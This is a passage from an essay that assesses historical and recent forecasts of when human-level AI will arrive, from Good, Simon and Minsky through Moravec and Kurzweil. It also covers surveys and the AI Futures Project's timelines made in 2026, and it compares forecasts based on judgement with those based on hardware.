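The hardware condition also has little effect on the result, because the language condition is nearly always met later. Training LLaMa-3.1-405B in 100 days takes more than 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, even if the chips never sit idle. That is over 4,000 times the speed in the middle brain estimate. If a laboratory could only just afford hardware that matched that estimate, and its budget never grew, it would have to wait about 20 years to afford such training, assuming chips kept improving at the recent rate and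 methods did not improve. If methods also improved threefold a year, it would wait less than six years.

The lag between language understanding and human-level AI also depends on computing. Developers used larger training runs, and more computing while the model works on a problem, to get from GPT-4's four-minute tasks to tasks of many hours. A forecaster who adds a fixed number of years to the date of language understanding assumes that this progress takes the same time whatever computing costs. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2023, when language understanding had already arrived, later progress would probably have been much slower.

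## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

Good, Simon and Minsky each used their own judgement to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and all three were decades too early. Forecasters who worked from the price of computing mostly gave dates that are still in the future, so nobody can yet say whether those dates are right.

The table counts a forecast as missed if its date passed without human-level AI on the strict definition, which no machine had met by December 2026. If the forecaster gave a range, the error is measured from its midpoint.

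| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | 1978 (1972 to 1988) | judgement | missed by 48 years so far |
| Simon | 1960 | 1980 | judgement | missed by 46 years so far |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | judgement | missed by 48 years so far |
| Good | 1965 | by 2000, "more probable than not" | judgement, after discussing hardware and language | missed by 26 years so far |
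| Minsky | 1967 | "within a generation", or about 1997 | judgement | missed by about 29 years so far |
| Good | 1970 | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | judgement | missed by 32 years so far |
| Minsky, according to *Life* | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | a quotation that Minsky denied | not scored |
| Moravec | 1988 | about 2028 | hardware | open |
| Waltz | 1988 | when computers match the brain | hardware | not scored |
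| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | hardware | open |
| Moravec | 1998 | about 2038 | hardware | open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | by about 2033 | hardware and neuroscience | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | by 2029 | hardware and brain scanning, with a conversation test | open |

None of these forecasters, including Good, calculated a date from hardware and language together.

Good's forecasts improved. In his 1958 lecture he expected to wait about 20 years, and the wait has already lasted 68, or 3.4 times as long. In 1970 he expected to wait 24 years, and the wait has lasted 56 so far, or 2.3 times as long.

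### What did Simon and Minsky predict?

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work they are relatively best at, even if machines could do it better. He could have expected people to keep some jobs even when machines were able to do all of them. It therefore seems fair to score his forecast, though with some doubt about what he meant.

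Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. Writers more often quote a bolder forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up".

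There are good reasons to believe him. Another researcher in the article complained that Darrach had invented quotations. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months with the right equipment.

Some people at the time were far more cautious. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work closely together for about 15 years before machines could do much important thinking alone. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong but hard to use for planning.

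### What do the collections of forecasts show?

In the 95 dated forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, forecasters most often placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 forecasts by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Good's three single-year forecasts, at 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, all fall within that range.

Forecasters may choose a date about twenty years away because it makes the work seem important, yet few people will check the forecast before the forecaster's career is over. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespans they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death.

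Fifteen of the forecasts had failed by 2012, and they looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought newer forecasts might therefore contain the same errors. They might, but 15 forecasts are not many, and the number of years ahead doesn't determine whether a forecast is right. If people in every decade predict human-level AI in twenty years, those who do so twenty years before it arrives will be correct.

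The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence. Their predicted dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues found that the predicted dates before 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but nobody can practice predicting the first human-level AI in this way.

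AI Impacts (2015) edited the same collection and interpreted the dates differently, recording the earliest year by which each person's statement implied that human-level AI would be more likely than not. The six oldest forecasts were all more optimistic than the median, which was 30 years ahead. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would be on the optimistic side about once in 64 times.

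Apart from those six, forecasts from before and after 2000 looked similar. But most were made within twenty years of each other, which left little time for opinion to change. The field's reputation for excessive optimism is due in large part to a few early statements.

The collection is also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser traced 46 of 65 individual forecasts to three sources: five to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 to one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. Most early papers on AI included no forecast of human-level AI, so many researchers may have been sceptical without saying so.

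People who volunteer a date may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, with an overall difference of roughly a decade. People who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to publish their forecasts because an early date makes a more exciting story.

### The 1972 survey

The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He reports these results:

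| Expected wait from 1972 | Latest or earliest date implied | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| more than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

The 59% who expected human-level AI within 50 years were wrong, unless they would have accepted a very low standard for it. The other 42% have been right so far. These researchers were much more cautious as a group than Good had been two years earlier, and Muehlhauser found no evidence that anyone asked them how confident they were.

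Public forecasts then nearly stopped. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to be careful about their predictions, and even the boom in expert systems in the early 1980s was mainly about useful products, not human-level AI. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's.

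### Did hardware-based dates do better than judgement?

In the scoring table, every forecast based on judgement failed, and no forecast based on hardware has failed yet. But the judgement forecasts all had deadlines of about 2000 or earlier, while most of the hardware forecasts run to 2028 or later. Someone who guessed in 1988 that human-level AI was forty years away would have the same record as Moravec. The 42% in the 1972 survey, whose answers were also judgements, have that record too.

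There have also been very few hardware forecasters, and their forecasts were not independent. Bostrom and Kurzweil both relied partly on Moravec's work, and Vinge used the same trend in the price of computing. If Moravec was wrong about how computing power relates to intelligence, the others probably were too.

Most of what these forecasters said about hardware was accurate. In 1988 Moravec expected ten trillion operations per second to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Computing reached those prices by 2003 and 2017. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach his upper estimate, 10^17 operations per second, between 2015 and 2024, and Summit passed it in 2018. Kurzweil was less accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy more than 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, but at the recent rate of improvement this will take until the late 2030s.

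These successes show that people can forecast the price of computing decades ahead, but not that human-level AI will follow at a predictable time. Nobody can tell from prices how much computing power human-level AI needs. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, someone who dates AI from Moore's law still has to judge how much is enough.

Thinking about hardware could have ruled out some very early dates, which is its clearest advantage. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped to make significant progress on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. One of them had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who expected AI from such computers had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

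No computer reached 10^13 operations per second, a low estimate of the brain's computing power, until 2002. A forecaster who had known this and treated that speed as the minimum for human-level AI would have rejected Simon's predicted date of 1980 and Good's of 1994. But the forecaster would have needed a good estimate of the brain's computing power. By Good's count of ten billion components, with one transistor for each neuron, the hardware was available in 1967, so the minimum would have ruled out almost no forecasts.

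The definition of human-level AI matters less for forecasts that have already failed than for those whose dates are still to come. If human-level AI had arrived by February 2026, as the *Nature* comment claims, Good's 1970 forecast was still 32 years too early. But Moravec's 1988 forecast was only about two years too late and Kurzweil's about three, which would be very accurate for forecasts made so far ahead. If human-level AI takes until 2050, both will have been more than twenty years too early.

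Kurzweil has a longer record on other technologies. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess predictions from his 1999 book and found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate. Some of his skill may carry over to forecasting human-level AI, but predicting products a decade ahead is easier, and he got the price of brain-scale computing wrong.

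### Being wrong in the other direction

In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how he mistakenly assumed, after so many early forecasts had failed, that human-level AI must be far away. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said he knew of nothing that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years.

Aaronson had thought that saying "perhaps thousands of years" expressed radical uncertainty. He later decided that he had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who expected things to stay much the same. In practice, his answer had worked like a confident forecast that nothing would happen soon.

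He still doesn't know of any principle that should have led him to predict the progress of neural networks. He had dismissed Kurzweil partly because dates such as 2045 seemed too precise to come from any sound method. In 2014 he thought that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet should be far better than existing ones, but he assumed that experts had a good reason for not trying this. Peter Norvig replied to the post that he had been similarly torn. He found some of Kurzweil's reasoning weak, but Kurzweil's predictions had been more accurate than his own, and over time he had begun to lean towards Kurzweil's view.

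Forecasts since 2025 have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts were somewhat closer. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

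Todd includes his own errors. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 did even worse on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help in November 2026. The researchers may have imagined a machine working with less guidance, but that would hardly explain an error of 28 years.

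These results concern tests and revenue more than AI's wider effects on the world. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

### What do forecasters extrapolate now?

The newest forecasts range from 2027 to 2050:

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI better than the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median) |
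| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say by about 2031, including 22% who say it exists |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that does AI research better than the best human team | probably 2027 |

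The blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares several of these forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report and scores his own predictions every year. Of last year's ten, he judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee objects that nobody will be able to score "AGI 2027" fairly, because Benaich hasn't defined it.

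Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Hassabis uses a very demanding definition, yet his date is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP panel's median.

Another difficulty is that forecasts can depend on breakthroughs, which are hard to date. In a survey of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), about 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it existed already or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have given both answers. If they were consistent, they expected the breakthrough very soon.

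Forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems do instead of comparing computers with brains. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, first used METR's time horizons. By August 2026 the group had added two other trends, the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. It used each trend to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose.

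The speed-up method is simple enough to work through. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of about May 2028. The calculation works like the one that converts the cost of Good's machine into a year, except that it uses a rising speed-up instead of a falling price.

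The forecast is also sensitive to its inputs. Staff at Anthropic reported an average speed-up of four times, while Kokotajlo's rough lower limit was 1.04. If the other numbers stay the same, a speed-up of four gives a date around September 2027, and 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030. Forecasters can check such numbers every few months, which nobody could do with an estimate of the brain's computing power, but the figure of 20 is still a judgement, as the brain estimate was.

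All three trends gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

These dates also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. After METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of them thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Hassabis has changed his estimate too, since Tom's Guide reports that as recently as December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years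 away.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are reacting too strongly. The AI Futures forecasters put a 35% to 65% chance on AI matching top experts at virtually all intellectual work by the end of 2027. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only how fast AI research is going. An AI that is superb at AI research might still need data from other fields to master them, and collecting those data may take a long time. This is a serious gap in the argument, because automated AI research would lead quickly to human-level AI only if the remaining skills followed quickly.

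In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts the trend itself. Work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks. Using OpenAI's data, he finds that the length of the real research tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He uses almost no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.
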